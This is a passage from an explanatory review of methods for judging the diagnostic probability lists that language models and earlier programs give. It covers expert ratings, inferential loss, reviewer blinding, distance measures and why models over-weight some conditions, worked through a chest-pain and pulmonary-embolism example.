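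The evaluation used 53 consecutive cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, the specialist whose knowledge the program contained. A pathologist with less experience of lymph nodes examined the slides and entered the features. Nathwani then saw the feature list and both versions' probability distributions, unlabelled and in random order. He rated each distribution from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (perfect) in answer to the question "how accurately does the distribution reflect your beliefs?" The first version averaged 7.99 and the second 8.94, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

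Heckerman and Nathwani then examined the 15 cases in which the two ratings differed by more than 1.5 points, and found causes for most of the differences. One was that the first version had combined some disease subtypes into single entries. Necrotising lymphadenitis, for example, has two subtypes. One always shows dead tissue and sometimes has many plasma cells, a type of immune cell. The other may show no dead tissue but never has many plasma cells. A lymph node with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore fits neither subtype, yet a program that combines them still assigns the disease some probability.

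A one-point difference in rating does not show whether the better version would matter to a patient. For that, Heckerman and Nathwani calculated the inferential loss, which is the expected cost of acting on the program's distribution instead of a reference distribution. The calculation has four steps:

1. Nathwani read the same list of features and wrote his own distribution, which served as the reference.
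2. For pairs of diseases, he judged how bad it would be to have one and receive a diagnosis of the other. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis is often fatal, while mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease costs the patient a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics. He put all of these on one scale, the micromort, which is a one-in-a-million chance of death.
3. For each distribution, the researchers found the diagnosis with the best expected outcome, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.
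4. They compared the two chosen diagnoses, using the reference probabilities for both.

As a formula:

inferential loss = Σ p(i) × u(i, r) − Σ p(i) × u(i, m)

Here p(i) is the reference probability of disease i, and u(i, d) is the value to the patient of having disease i and receiving diagnosis d. r is the diagnosis chosen from the reference distribution, and m is the one chosen from the program's distribution.

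The average loss was 340 micromorts for the first version and 16 for the second. Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, so the second version was worth about $6,000 more per case, which would cover the cost of the roughly 40 extra hours of building it after three cases. The averages depend on very few patients, because the loss is zero whenever a version leads to the same diagnosis as the reference. This happened in 47 of the 53 cases for the first version and 50 for the second. The difference between the averages (p = 0.08) was less certain than the difference in ratings.

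The chest-pain case shows how a wrong probability can lead to no loss. Suppose an unnecessary scan does 1 unit of harm, failing to scan a patient with a clot does 30, and nothing else matters. At the model's 25% for pulmonary embolism, the expected harm is 7.5 units without a scan and 0.75 with one. At the reviewer's 5%, it is 1.5 without a scan and 0.95 with one. Scanning is the better choice at either probability, so the loss is zero. If a missed clot does only 10 units of harm, scanning is still better at the model's probability (0.75 against 2.5), but waiting is better at the reviewer's (0.5 against 0.95). Acting on the model's figure then leads to a loss of 0.45 units. A study that measured only inferential loss would miss the error in the 25% figure whenever the scan was worth doing anyway.

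The two measures can give different answers, as Heckerman found in an earlier experiment (*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, 2013, first published in 1988). He used three methods to calculate probabilities for 24 cases, and Nathwani rated the resulting distributions. Two of the methods had the same expected loss, but Nathwani gave one an average of 8.52 out of 10 and the other 7.33 (p = 0.07). The lower-rated method usually spread the probability more evenly, so the ratings seem to have reflected a difference in the percentages that did not affect the chosen diagnoses. The third method averaged 0.03. Its expected loss was about 10,000 micromorts higher than that of the others, equivalent to an extra 1-in-100 risk of death. Unlike the rating, this figure shows how serious the method's errors were.

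The rating was also much faster. Nathwani took less than a minute per case to rate three distributions, but about 20 hours to work out the values of the possible outcomes.

The main weakness of both experiments is that one person, Nathwani, supplied the program's probabilities, the ratings, the reference distributions and the values of the outcomes. A high score means that the program reproduced his judgment, which could have been wrong. Heckerman and Nathwani concluded that the second version was at least as accurate as the expert, because its loss of 16 micromorts was not significantly different from zero. They argued that the design was strict, since the program could never score better than the expert even if it was more accurate. But the expert's loss was zero by definition, and only three cases had any loss, so the non-significant result is weak evidence that the program and the expert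 were equally good.

### Choosing and describing the cases

Many current studies use the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, real cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as diagnostic puzzles. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used 302 of these cases to test AMIE, a Google language model adapted for diagnosis. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) used the same series for CaBot, a system that writes a discussion of a case in the style of the expert who presented it.

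These cases have firm final diagnoses, which makes lists easy to score, but they are a poor test of probabilities because editors choose them for being difficult or unusual. A model that gives a rare disease a 2% probability may be right about patients who arrive with those symptoms but look badly wrong on a set of cases where the answer is often a rare disease. Reviewers who recognise the format may also raise their estimates for rare conditions. A study of probabilities that uses such cases would have to tell reviewers which population to assume, such as all patients with this presentation at a general hospital.

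Everyday cases more closely reflect how often diseases ordinarily occur. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to an AI system built on Google's Gemini, and physicians reviewed 517 of the conversations. The diagnoses used for scoring are less certain, because participants reported what a healthcare provider had told them. The physicians also had to rely on the questions the AI had asked. For *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) collected 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service. Many lack test results or a full history, so several diagnoses remain possible.

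A sample can also cover rare diseases without letting them dominate the result. For his 1988 experiment, Heckerman selected referred cases at random but allowed no two with the same diagnosis. He then weighted each result by how common the disease was. The selection still favoured difficult cases, and Nathwani thought 70% of the cases selected were harder than average.

The person who describes a case can influence the result as much as the person who selects it. Heckerman and Nathwani did not let the expert enter the features, because experts tend to recognise the disease at once and then report mostly the features that confirm it. Such descriptions could not be used to tell the two versions of Pathfinder apart, because both did well on them. Less specialised pathologists missed or misread some features. In a separate study, those mistakes hid the difference between the versions when the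 researchers used the patient's true disease as the standard. This is why Nathwani based the reference distribution on the same feature list that the program received.

The same applies to written cases for language models. An author who already knows that a patient had an embolism may mention the long flight and leave out the heavy lifting. A high probability for embolism may then be reasonable for the text but too high for the patient as originally seen. Reviewers can only judge whether the probabilities fit the text. In the AMIE study, the physicians saw images and tables from the case reports, while the model received only the history as text.

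### Reviewers and what they know

Most of these studies collected only one judgment of each list. Nathwani rated every Pathfinder distribution. For AMIE, 19 specialists shared the cases, and one specialist from the relevant field reviewed each case. Five internal medicine physicians, two fully trained and three residents, reviewed CaBot's discussions, and only four cases went to two reviewers. Three family physicians shared the work on SymptomAI. With one judgment per list, readers can't tell how much a score depends on the reviewer, and McDuff and colleagues say future comparisons should analyse agreement between raters. The number of reviewers and cases a study needs depends on how small an error it has to detect.

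AMIE's specialists each wrote their own list of five to ten diagnoses before they rated anyone else's. This follows the principle of recording an independent opinion first, except that the specialists had already read the whole published report, including the final diagnosis and the expert's discussion. Their lists were therefore not what they would have written for a patient without a diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis does no harm when reviewers check whether a list contains the right answer, but it would distort a plausibility review, because a reviewer who knows that the patient had an embolism is likely to find a 25% probability of embolism more reasonable than one who does not.

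Breda and colleagues withheld the patient's reported diagnosis for longer. For each conversation, two of the three physicians read the transcript without the AI's diagnoses, and each listed five possible diagnoses without using any other electronic tools. The third physician then ranked their lists and SymptomAI's without knowing the source of each list or the patient's reported diagnosis. The roles rotated, so each physician wrote lists for two thirds of the cases and ranked lists for the other third.

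This arrangement prevents physicians from ranking their own lists, but it also means the physician doing the ranking had no recorded opinion of their own on the case to compare with the three lists. Because there were only three physicians, each always judged the same two colleagues against the model. Unusually weak lists from one physician would have affected two thirds of the comparisons.

In Heckerman's experiment, Nathwani first made an independent estimate by writing a full distribution from the list of features. He then saw the three computed distributions, rated them, and wrote a second distribution while he could still consult his first. His two distributions led to almost the same expected outcome, with an average difference of 84 micromorts, which was not statistically significant. He therefore seems to have been harder to influence than the physicians in the anchoring experiments,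 but he was one specialist working in his own field.

### Hiding the source

To keep opinions about AI from affecting the ratings, McDuff and colleagues did not tell their specialists that any of the lists might come from an AI. They presented the lists in random order and checked beforehand for obvious differences in formatting. The lists still differed in length, since AMIE's prompt requested ten diagnoses and physicians working without help gave a median of six. The researchers checked that the longer lists did not explain AMIE's advantage in including the final diagnosis, but a list's length could still have revealed its source or affected the specialists' other ratings.

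Breda and colleagues removed all explanations and showed each list as numbered diagnosis names. This hides the source well but removes the evidence a reviewer might need to understand an unexpected entry.

To test its blinding, the CaBot study had each physician read CaBot's discussion of a case and the published expert's discussion of the same case, in random order, and say whether an AI or a person wrote each one. The physicians were right in 16 of 62 judgments (26%), whereas guessing would have given about 50%. This suggests that they did notice a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, often taking CaBot's text for the human one. If so, any prejudice against AI would have lowered the published experts' scores. However, the 62 judgments came in pairs, so they amount to only about 31 independent comparisons. Buckley and colleagues interpret the result differently, taking it to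 mean that the physicians could not tell the two apart.

Reviewers can also identify a distribution's source from its numbers. One of Heckerman's three methods produced values that rarely added up to 100%, so he rescaled them before Nathwani saw them. Physicians often give round numbers, so a model's 23% would be easy to identify next to a list of multiples of five. A study could round both distributions to the nearest 5% if probabilities below 5% are not important for the case.

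### Scales for rating lists

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, the preprint of the AMIE study, give the full wording of three scales:

- **Quality (1 to 5)** measures how close the list came to including the final diagnosis. A 5 means that the list includes it, a 4 that it has something very close, and a 3 that it has something closely related that might have helped. A 2 means that the nearest entry is related but unlikely to help, and a 1 that nothing is related.
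- **Appropriateness (1 to 5)** runs from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate", in comparison with the specialist's own list.
- **Comprehensiveness (1 to 4)** uses the specialist's own list as the standard. A 4 means that all reasonable candidates are present, and a 1 that major candidates are missing.

AMIE's lists averaged 4.34 for appropriateness, compared with 3.74 for physicians working without help, 3.80 for physicians using search engines and 4.06 for physicians using AMIE. (The published paper also gives AMIE's average as 4.43, with no explanation for the difference.) AMIE's lists received the top score for quality in 54% of cases and for comprehensiveness in 55%.

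None of these scores measures probabilities, because the lists had none. The quality scale also ignores order, so a list with the answer in tenth place still scores 5. AMIE included the final diagnosis in 177 of the 302 cases but ranked it first in only 89, so about half of its successful lists had at least one other diagnosis above the right one. Adding a weak diagnosis to the end of a list can't lower its score for quality or comprehensiveness, although a specialist might mark the list down for appropriateness. In a distribution, every added diagnosis takes probability from the others, and a score based on the percentages would reflect that.

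Buckley and colleagues had physicians rate 44 discussions from 1 to 5 on the overall quality of the differential, the justification for each diagnosis, the citations and how engaging the text was for learners. CaBot scored higher than the published experts on all four. The justification rating comes closest to a plausibility review because it covers the evidence for each diagnosis, but a well-argued diagnosis can still be given far too much weight. CaBot's ratings also apply to text that its designers had adjusted to sound like an expert's.

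Ranking avoids one problem with numerical scales, that some reviewers give higher marks than others. SymptomAI's list ranked first in more than half of the 517 cases, compared with the third expected by chance. But the best of three lists may still be poor, which Breda and colleagues partly addressed with extra questions. The physicians who wrote lists also rated their confidence in their own diagnoses and whether the conversation contained enough information. The physician who ranked the lists rated how similar they were, which helps identify cases where ranking first meant little because the lists were very similar.

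After the ranking, Breda and colleagues revealed which list was SymptomAI's, and the physician rated that list for appropriateness and completeness. The physician then saw the reported diagnosis for the first time and marked its position in each of the three lists. The paper describes this last step as blinded, but under the procedure it reports, the physician already knew which list was the AI's. The ranking is therefore better protected from bias than the accuracy scores.

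### Comparing a list with reference sets

Li and colleagues replaced the single correct answer with three sets of diagnoses for each patient's question. The plausible set contains everything consistent with the information given, up to ten diagnoses. The highly likely set and the safety-critical set are parts of it, usually with one to three diagnoses each. The safety-critical set covers severe conditions that a clinician would need to consider immediately or rule out. The researchers then calculated three proportions:

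- plausibility = listed diagnoses that are in the plausible set / all listed diagnoses
- highly likely coverage = highly likely diagnoses that the list includes / all highly likely diagnoses
- safety-critical coverage = safety-critical diagnoses that the list includes / all safety-critical diagnoses

Li and colleagues also counted the diagnoses in each list. Separate measures show trade-offs that a single score would hide. When the researchers had a model rewrite patients' questions as neutral clinical descriptions, the tested models' lists became shorter and more plausible but included fewer of the highly likely and safety-critical diagnoses.

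Suppose that in the chest-pain case all five named diagnoses are plausible, chest-wall pain and "pneumonia or pleurisy" are highly likely, and pulmonary embolism and acute coronary syndrome are safety-critical. Excluding "other", the model and the reviewer both score 100% on all three measures, because the formulas do not use the percentages. A small change to the formulas would reveal the disagreement between the model and the reviewer. Adding the probabilities of the highly likely diagnoses gives 45% for the model (30 + 15) and 75% for the reviewer (50 + 25).

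The reference sets came from three language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5), not from physicians. A diagnosis entered a set if at least two of the models proposed it. A list can therefore score well by repeating an error that these models share.

Two clinicians independently edited the sets for 50 of the questions. Li and colleagues counted an error only when both clinicians made the same kind of correction. The safety-critical set contained a wrong diagnosis for 1 question and lacked a needed one for 10. The highly likely set contained a wrong diagnosis for 4 questions and lacked a needed one for 2. These estimates are low because they exclude errors that only one clinician noticed.

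The rule also replaces adjudication, in which reviewers discuss a disagreement or refer it to another expert. Adjudication was rare in these studies, mainly because there is no disagreement to resolve when only one reviewer judges an answer. Buckley and colleagues did use discussion in a separate test of CaBot on patients with rare diseases. One genetic counsellor compared each answer with the confirmed or suspected diagnosis, and two counsellors discussed the difficult cases until they agreed. Discussion works for deciding whether two disease names match, but two physicians who put the probability of pulmonary embolism at 5% and 25% may both have good reasons. Researchers should therefore keep the original estimates even if the physicians later agree on one.

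### Measuring the distance between two distributions

If reviewer and model have both given a probability to every entry, a researcher can compare the distributions without asking anyone for a rating. One simple measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

Here p(i) and q(i) are the two probabilities for entry i. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no diagnosis in common.

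In the chest-pain case, the differences are 20 percentage points for chest-wall pain, 20 for pulmonary embolism, 10 for pneumonia or pleurisy, 5 for acute coronary syndrome, 0 for pericarditis and 5 for "other". They total 60 points, and half of that, or 30 points, gives a distance of 0.30. This is also the share of the probability that would have to move to make the distributions match. In the model's distribution, 20 points would have to come from pulmonary embolism and 5 each from acute coronary syndrome and "other", with 20 going to chest-wall pain and 10 to pneumonia or pleurisy.

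The distance does not show which diagnoses the model and reviewer disagree about. Suppose a second model gave chest-wall pain 20% and pneumonia or pleurisy 55%, and otherwise matched the reviewer. Its distance would also be 0.30, but it would agree with the reviewer about the clot. Differences between small probabilities also have little effect on the distance. If a reviewer gave aortic dissection 0.1% and a model gave it 2%, this twentyfold difference would account for only about 0.02 of the distance. The difference for each entry therefore needs to appear next to the total.

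The result also depends on how the list groups diagnoses. If someone merges pulmonary embolism with pneumonia or pleurisy in a single entry for lung disease, the model gives that entry 40% and the reviewer gives it 30%. The distance drops from 0.30 to 0.20, although the original estimates have not changed. For a fair comparison, the model and the reviewer need to use the same entries, either fixed in advance or matched by someone who has not seen the percentages.

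Heckerman mentions two other measures, relative entropy and the Brier score. The Brier score uses squared differences, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones. Relative entropy depends on the ratio between probabilities, so it is better at finding errors in rare diagnoses. But it becomes infinite if the model gives 0% to a diagnosis that the reviewer considers possible, however closely the other probabilities match. Like the total variation distance, both measure disagreement with the reviewer, so a model with better probabilities than the reviewer's would also score badly.

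*AcuityBench* (2026) compares models' and physicians' distributions over how urgently a patient needs care, rather than over possible diagnoses. Urgency is easier to compare this way because a study can define a few levels that everyone uses. Diagnoses have many overlapping names and vary in detail, so someone has to match them before calculating the distance between two distributions.

### Which errors each design can detect

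A probability can be wrong without changing the order of the list. In the chest-pain case, the model could have given chest-wall pain 90% and still ranked every other diagnosis as before. The table compares how the scores would be affected by this kind of error, a wrong order and a missing diagnosis.

| Score | Wrong percentages, right order | Wrong order | Missing diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder: expert rating of the distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
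| Pathfinder: inferential loss | Only if the best diagnosis changes | Only if the best diagnosis changes | Only if the best diagnosis changes |
| AMIE: quality | No | No | Only if it is the final diagnosis |
| AMIE: appropriateness | No | Possibly | Yes |
| AMIE: comprehensiveness | No | No | Yes |
| CaBot: overall quality | Only if the text states a likelihood | Possibly | Yes |
| SymptomAI: ranking of three lists | No | Possibly | Yes |
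| Green Shielding: coverage of the sets | No | No | Only if it is highly likely or safety-critical |
| Total variation distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the error can affect the score, although a reviewer may not always notice it. Adding percentages to AMIE's or SymptomAI's lists would not by itself turn those studies into reviews of probabilities, because a physician could still answer every question from the diagnosis names alone. Nathwani's question did cover the percentages, but he rated the distribution as a whole, so finding the entry responsible for a low score required examining the case separately.

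## Conditions given too much probability

Pulmonary embolism is the entry that most needs explaining in the chest-pain case. The model gives it a probability of 25%, and the reviewer gives it 5%. If the reviewer is right, pulmonary embolism is over-weighted, meaning that its probability is higher than the evidence and the condition's frequency support. A model could make this error by ignoring how rare the condition is, or by basing its frequency on medical writing instead of on patients. It could also treat a dangerous diagnosis as a likely one, or count related findings as separate evidence. Researchers have direct evidence that language models misjudge how common diseases are, but only indirect evidence for the influence of medical writing. They have hardly tested whether danger or double counting inflates the probabilities a model states.

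### Ignoring how common a condition is

Base-rate neglect means using a wrong starting probability, or none at all. *Medical student syndrome* links it to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a diagnosis by how closely the patient fits the typical picture of the disease. Someone with sudden pain when breathing in may fit the picture of a pulmonary embolism well but still be much more likely to have a strained muscle.

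A related error, the inverse fallacy, is to mistake a test's sensitivity for the probability that a person who tests positive has the disease. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* reports that Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists a breast cancer problem that required Bayes' rule, and 79% failed to solve it.

Language models often lack information about how common diseases are. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on facts about real populations, gives the example of someone with persistent fatigue who wonders whether they have diabetes. A reliable answer depends on how common diabetes is among similar people, and the models tested lacked that information. Models can also misrepresent who gets a disease. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared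 patient cases written by three Chinese models with national data. In one model's hypertension cases, 79.2% of the patients were men, compared with 42.4% nationally. If the same association affected its diagnoses, the model would overestimate the probability of hypertension in men.

Some newer models do better on well-documented rates, as o1-preview did for breast cancer before a mammogram.

### Two models and 660 hospital patients

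Gao and colleagues tested whether models could turn general medical knowledge into probabilities for real patients. They used the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Physicians had reviewed these records and found sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers converted each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text describing a hospitalised patient who was "getting worse".

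The researchers gave the text to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023, and to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, from 2024. For each condition, they recorded the percentage the model stated and separately calculated a probability from its token scores for "Yes" and "No". For comparison, they trained a conventional machine-learning classifier on the same patients' records, testing it each time on patients it had not seen.

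Neither the token probabilities nor the stated probabilities were useful for distinguishing patients with a condition from patients without it. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%. The token probabilities averaged 49.9% and the stated probabilities 50.9%.

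The expected calibration errors measure how far the probabilities were from the observed frequencies. In cells with two figures, Mistral's comes first and Llama 3's second.

| Condition | Patients who had it | Token probability | Stated probability | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 43% | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Arrhythmia | 16% | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.25 | 0.02 |
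| Heart failure | 11% | 0.21 / 0.25 | 0.59 / 0.77 | 0.10 |

The token probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%. A probability of about 33% for every patient is somewhat too low for sepsis, twice as high as it should be for arrhythmia and three times as high as it should be for heart failure. The errors in the table closely follow this pattern, so they mostly result from the model giving nearly the same probability for three conditions that occur at different frequencies.

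The stated probabilities for heart failure were much too high. Expected calibration error doesn't show whether estimates were too high or too low, but the direction can be calculated here, assuming that the error refers to the probability of having the condition. Only 11% of patients had heart failure, so estimates that were too low could contribute at most 0.11 to the average gap. At least 0.48 of Mistral's error of 0.59 must therefore have come from estimates that were too high, so its average stated probability was at least 48%. By the same calculation, Llama 3's average was at least 66%.

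Llama 3's figures were also unstable. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the text, its error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. A patient's sex is not informative enough to explain that change. More likely, the new wording moved the model from one percentage it often gives to another that happened to be near 11%. A reviewer who sees the output of only one prompt could therefore judge the model's estimate for heart failure to be either accurate or badly wrong.

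The trained classifier performed better than the models on all three conditions, so the records contained useful information. The researchers also trained a classifier on each model's internal numerical representation of the patient. For sepsis, this nearly matched the classifier trained on the original data, so the models had encoded relevant details that their probabilities did not reflect. The comparison favours the classifiers, because they could learn how common each condition was at this hospital, while the models had to estimate this.

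Gao and colleagues report that the models performed worse on the less common conditions. The study covered only three conditions, so it is hard to attribute the difference to frequency alone. Laboratory results are also better at revealing sepsis than an arrhythmia, and the text included no heart tracing. In the preprint, *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers asked for more work on low-prevalence conditions in particular. Both models are now old and lacked the training in extended reasoning that later models received, so a reviewer can't assume that a current system makes errors of this size.

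### Diseases that medical texts mention often

The amount written about a disease depends on how dangerous, puzzling or instructive it is, as well as how many people have it. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well a simple program could diagnose using only word counts. They took 719 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, each with five possible diagnoses, and had GPT-4o extract five clinical features from each question. The program counted how often each diagnosis appeared in a large collection of training text, and how often it appeared near each feature. It then put these counts into Bayes' rule, using the number of mentions of a disease in place of its frequency among patients.

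The program chose the right diagnosis in 46.7% of questions, whereas guessing would get 20%. OLMo 7B, a 2024 model trained on the same collection of text, got 44.1%. With a second collection, the program got 44.5% and the 2023 model LLaMA 65B got 47.0%.

These results do not show that the models also work by counting mentions. If they did, the program and the model should answer the same questions correctly, but OLMo and the program were both right on only 24.8%, compared with about 20.6% if their successes were unrelated. The experiment does show that an examination score reveals little about how well a model knows how common diseases are. Suppose that disease A is ten times as common as disease B among patients, but texts mention B twice as often. A program that uses mentions as its starting probabilities overestimates the odds of B against A by a factor of 20, and may still pass an examination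 that often asks about B.

Several 2026 studies grouped models' diagnostic accuracy by how common the disease was. In *MoBayes* (2026), which used simulated patients with 49 diseases, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 working alone dropped sharply on the rarest third. The paper attributes this to training text, arguing that the model gives disproportionate probability to diseases that are written about more. The baseline model in *MeDxAgent* (2026) correctly diagnosed 56.3% of cases of common diseases, 55.4% of uncommon ones and 37.1% of rare ones. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) found that accuracy peaked for diseases affecting 1 to 9 people in 100,000 and fell almost to zero for the rarest. The accuracy of a search tool that matched patients' features to diseases stayed nearly level, so harder cases alone do not explain the drop.

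These results fit the idea that models diagnose a disease better when more has been written about it. But the studies measured how often a model found a disease in patients who had it, whereas over-weighting affects patients who don't have it. A model that gave every patient with chest pain a high probability of pulmonary embolism would do well on the patients who had a clot. Showing that text frequency causes over-weighting would require the probabilities the model gave for a disease in patients without it.

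*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives an example of this type of error. A young woman has a mobile breast lump, and the model picks cancer, although a benign lump called a fibroadenoma is far more common at her age. The example does not show how often such errors happen. The same answer could come from a tendency to favour the more dangerous diagnosis.

### Treating a dangerous diagnosis as a likely one

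Physicians seem to give some conditions too much probability, as their estimates for aortic dissection suggested. The evidence on language models mostly concerns how urgently they recommend care. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* reports that, in large evaluations, GPT-4 often overestimated the need for hospital admission compared with emergency physicians.

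Newer models don't all lean towards caution. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored three models' responses to questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each model. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was too urgent in 5.3% of responses and not urgent enough in 4.7%. Grok 4.1 recommended care that was too urgent in 7.3% and not urgent enough, the more dangerous error, in 13.3%.

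*Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026) comes closest to testing probabilities, rather than recommendations to go to hospital, for the chest-pain case. The revised Geneva score is a validated rule that adds points for eight findings and sorts patients into low, intermediate or high probability of pulmonary embolism. Heston and Hwang gave Claude Opus 4.8 all 384 possible combinations of the findings, without naming the score, and asked it to choose one of the three categories for each.

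When asked to assign points to the findings, the model reproduced the published values in all 20 attempts. But its categories matched the score for only 41.7% or 62.6% of combinations, depending on whether the prompt listed absent findings as well as present ones. When they differed, the model nearly always chose the lower category. In 2% to 3% of comparisons, adding a risk factor led the model to choose a lower category. If the model had confused danger with likelihood, it should have chosen categories that were too high.

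The study tested one model against a score, without patient outcomes, and most real patients have far fewer risk factors than the test cases did on average. So it can't show that the model would underestimate the probability of pulmonary embolism in a clinic. But it gives reviewers good reason not to assume that AI systems always exaggerate the probability of dangerous conditions.

### Counting the same evidence twice

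Counting related findings as if they were independent can make a probability much too high. Suppose a patient has a 5% probability of pulmonary embolism before anyone considers a swollen, painful leg. If swelling and pain each had a likelihood ratio of 2.5, multiplying them would give 6.25 and raise the probability to about 25%. If the pain comes from the swelling and adds nothing new, the correct ratio is 2.5 and the probability is about 12%, so double counting alone could produce a figure as high as the model's.

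The counting program of Jia and colleagues has this weakness because it treats all features as independent. In one question about a patient with myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, the five features included muscle weakness, difficulty climbing stairs and reduced muscle strength. The program chose the right diagnosis, but it counted what is largely one finding three times. When its leading diagnosis scored above 0.99 out of 1, it was right only 59.4% of the time. Double counting probably contributed to that overconfidence, though the counts are also crude.

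*BayesPath* (2026), a system for reading pathology slides, has the same problem because its views all come from a single slide. One remedy it describes, a tempered update, reduces the influence of each observation. If two observations each have a ratio of 2.5, raising each ratio to the power of one half makes their combined ratio 2.5 instead of 6.25.

This is an established fault in programs that multiply likelihoods explicitly. It is less clear whether language models make the same mistake when they state a percentage. *BayesPath* cites earlier work that found models' estimates depart from Bayes' rule and stop changing early as evidence accumulates, which would mean the models give later findings too little weight.

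### Finding the evidence for 25%

A reviewer can test a high probability without knowing how the model produced it. The reviewer divides the model's odds by their own, as before, which gives a required likelihood ratio of about 6.3 for pulmonary embolism. They then look for one or more findings that could account for that ratio.

*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* gives the example of a patient with a 5% probability of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, who then has a positive CT scan. The scan has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%, so its likelihood ratio is 3.4 and the positive result raises the probability to only about 15%. Reaching 25% would take a likelihood ratio nearly twice as high.

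The revised Geneva score is a convenient list of places to look. Its findings are:

- age over 65
- a previous clot in the leg or lung
- surgery or a leg fracture in the past month
- active cancer
- pain in one leg
- coughing up blood
- a raised heart rate (with some points from 75 beats per minute, which is still normal)
- tenderness over the deep veins of a leg that is also swollen

The text of the chest-pain case mentions only one of these, a normal pulse. The patient does have pain on breathing in, but the reviewer already counted that in reaching 5%, and it also fits pleurisy and chest-wall pain. Unless the full case contains something else, the 25% is unsupported. If it mentioned a recent operation that the reviewer had overlooked, the 5% would need to change instead. A published likelihood ratio would then be safer than an estimate, since practitioners greatly overrated a positive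 stress test.

Differences between patient groups can also explain part of the gap. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact* that 10% to 15% of patients who come to emergency departments with chest pain have acute coronary syndrome. In their own group of 16,428 patients at Chinese referral hospitals, the figure was 31.7%. The odds of the syndrome were therefore 2.6 to 4.2 times higher in the referral group, the same change that a finding with a likelihood ratio in that range would produce. An estimate that suits a referral hospital could look much too high in an ordinary emergency department.

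Developers with local records can use them to correct a model's output. *LAVA* (2025), a system that estimates causes of death from interviews, asks GPT-5 to rank up to five causes. It replaces the model's probabilities with a weight for each rank, then divides the remaining probability among all other causes according to how common they are locally. Local frequencies therefore directly affect only the causes GPT-5 did not list. If the model ranked a rare cause first too often, that cause would still receive the weight for first place.

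The check is only as accurate as the reviewer's own starting probability. Reaching 25% takes a likelihood ratio of 3 from a starting probability of 10%, but a ratio of 33 from 1%. A reviewer who is unsure can calculate the ratio for the lowest and highest starting probabilities they would accept. If no finding could supply even the smaller ratio, they can reject the model's figure with some confidence.

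### When the error changes a decision

An over-weighted condition matters to a patient if it leads to a different action. Let p be the probability of a clot. Let B be the benefit of scanning a patient who has one, compared with not scanning, and H the harm of scanning a patient who does not. The expected gain from scanning is:

p × B − (1 − p) × H

Scanning is worthwhile when this is above zero. The two sides balance when p × B equals (1 − p) × H, and solving for p gives the action threshold:

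threshold = H / (H + B)

If scanning a patient without a clot does 3 units of harm and scanning a patient with one brings 17 units of benefit, the physician should order a scan when the probability of a clot is above 3/20, or 15%. At the model's estimate of 25%, the expected gain from a scan is 0.25 × 17 − 0.75 × 3, or 2 units, so the physician should order it. At the reviewer's estimate of 5%, a scan has an expected loss of 2 units (0.05 × 17 − 0.95 × 3 = −2), so the physician should not order it. If 5% is correct and a hospital follows the model for 1,000 such patients, it scans 950 people without a clot to find the 50 who have one, for a net loss of 2,000 units.

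The 15% is only an assumption to make the arithmetic clear. The earlier examples, in which missing a clot was 30 or 10 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, correspond to thresholds of 3.2% and 9.1%. With a threshold of 3.2%, both estimates lead to a scan, and with a threshold of 40%, neither does. The error changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the two probabilities. A blood test does less harm than a scan and therefore has a lower threshold, so a physician might reasonably order one at either probability.

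Software that acts on a model's probabilities also needs a threshold for accepting an answer, and a threshold that works for one model may not work for another. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, the model Clef had the lowest observed calibration error on 52 diagnostic cases, but its confidence rarely reached the threshold.

### Stating urgency separately

Some over-weighting might be deliberate, or at least welcome. A missed pulmonary embolism can kill within hours. Heston and Hwang cite an estimate of 370,000 deaths related to venous clots in six European countries in one year. Sudden fatal pulmonary embolism accounted for 34% of these deaths, and doctors had diagnosed the clot before death in only 7%. By this reasoning, a cautious system should place dangerous conditions high on the list, and an exaggerated 25% is acceptable because it makes sure that someone considers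 a clot.

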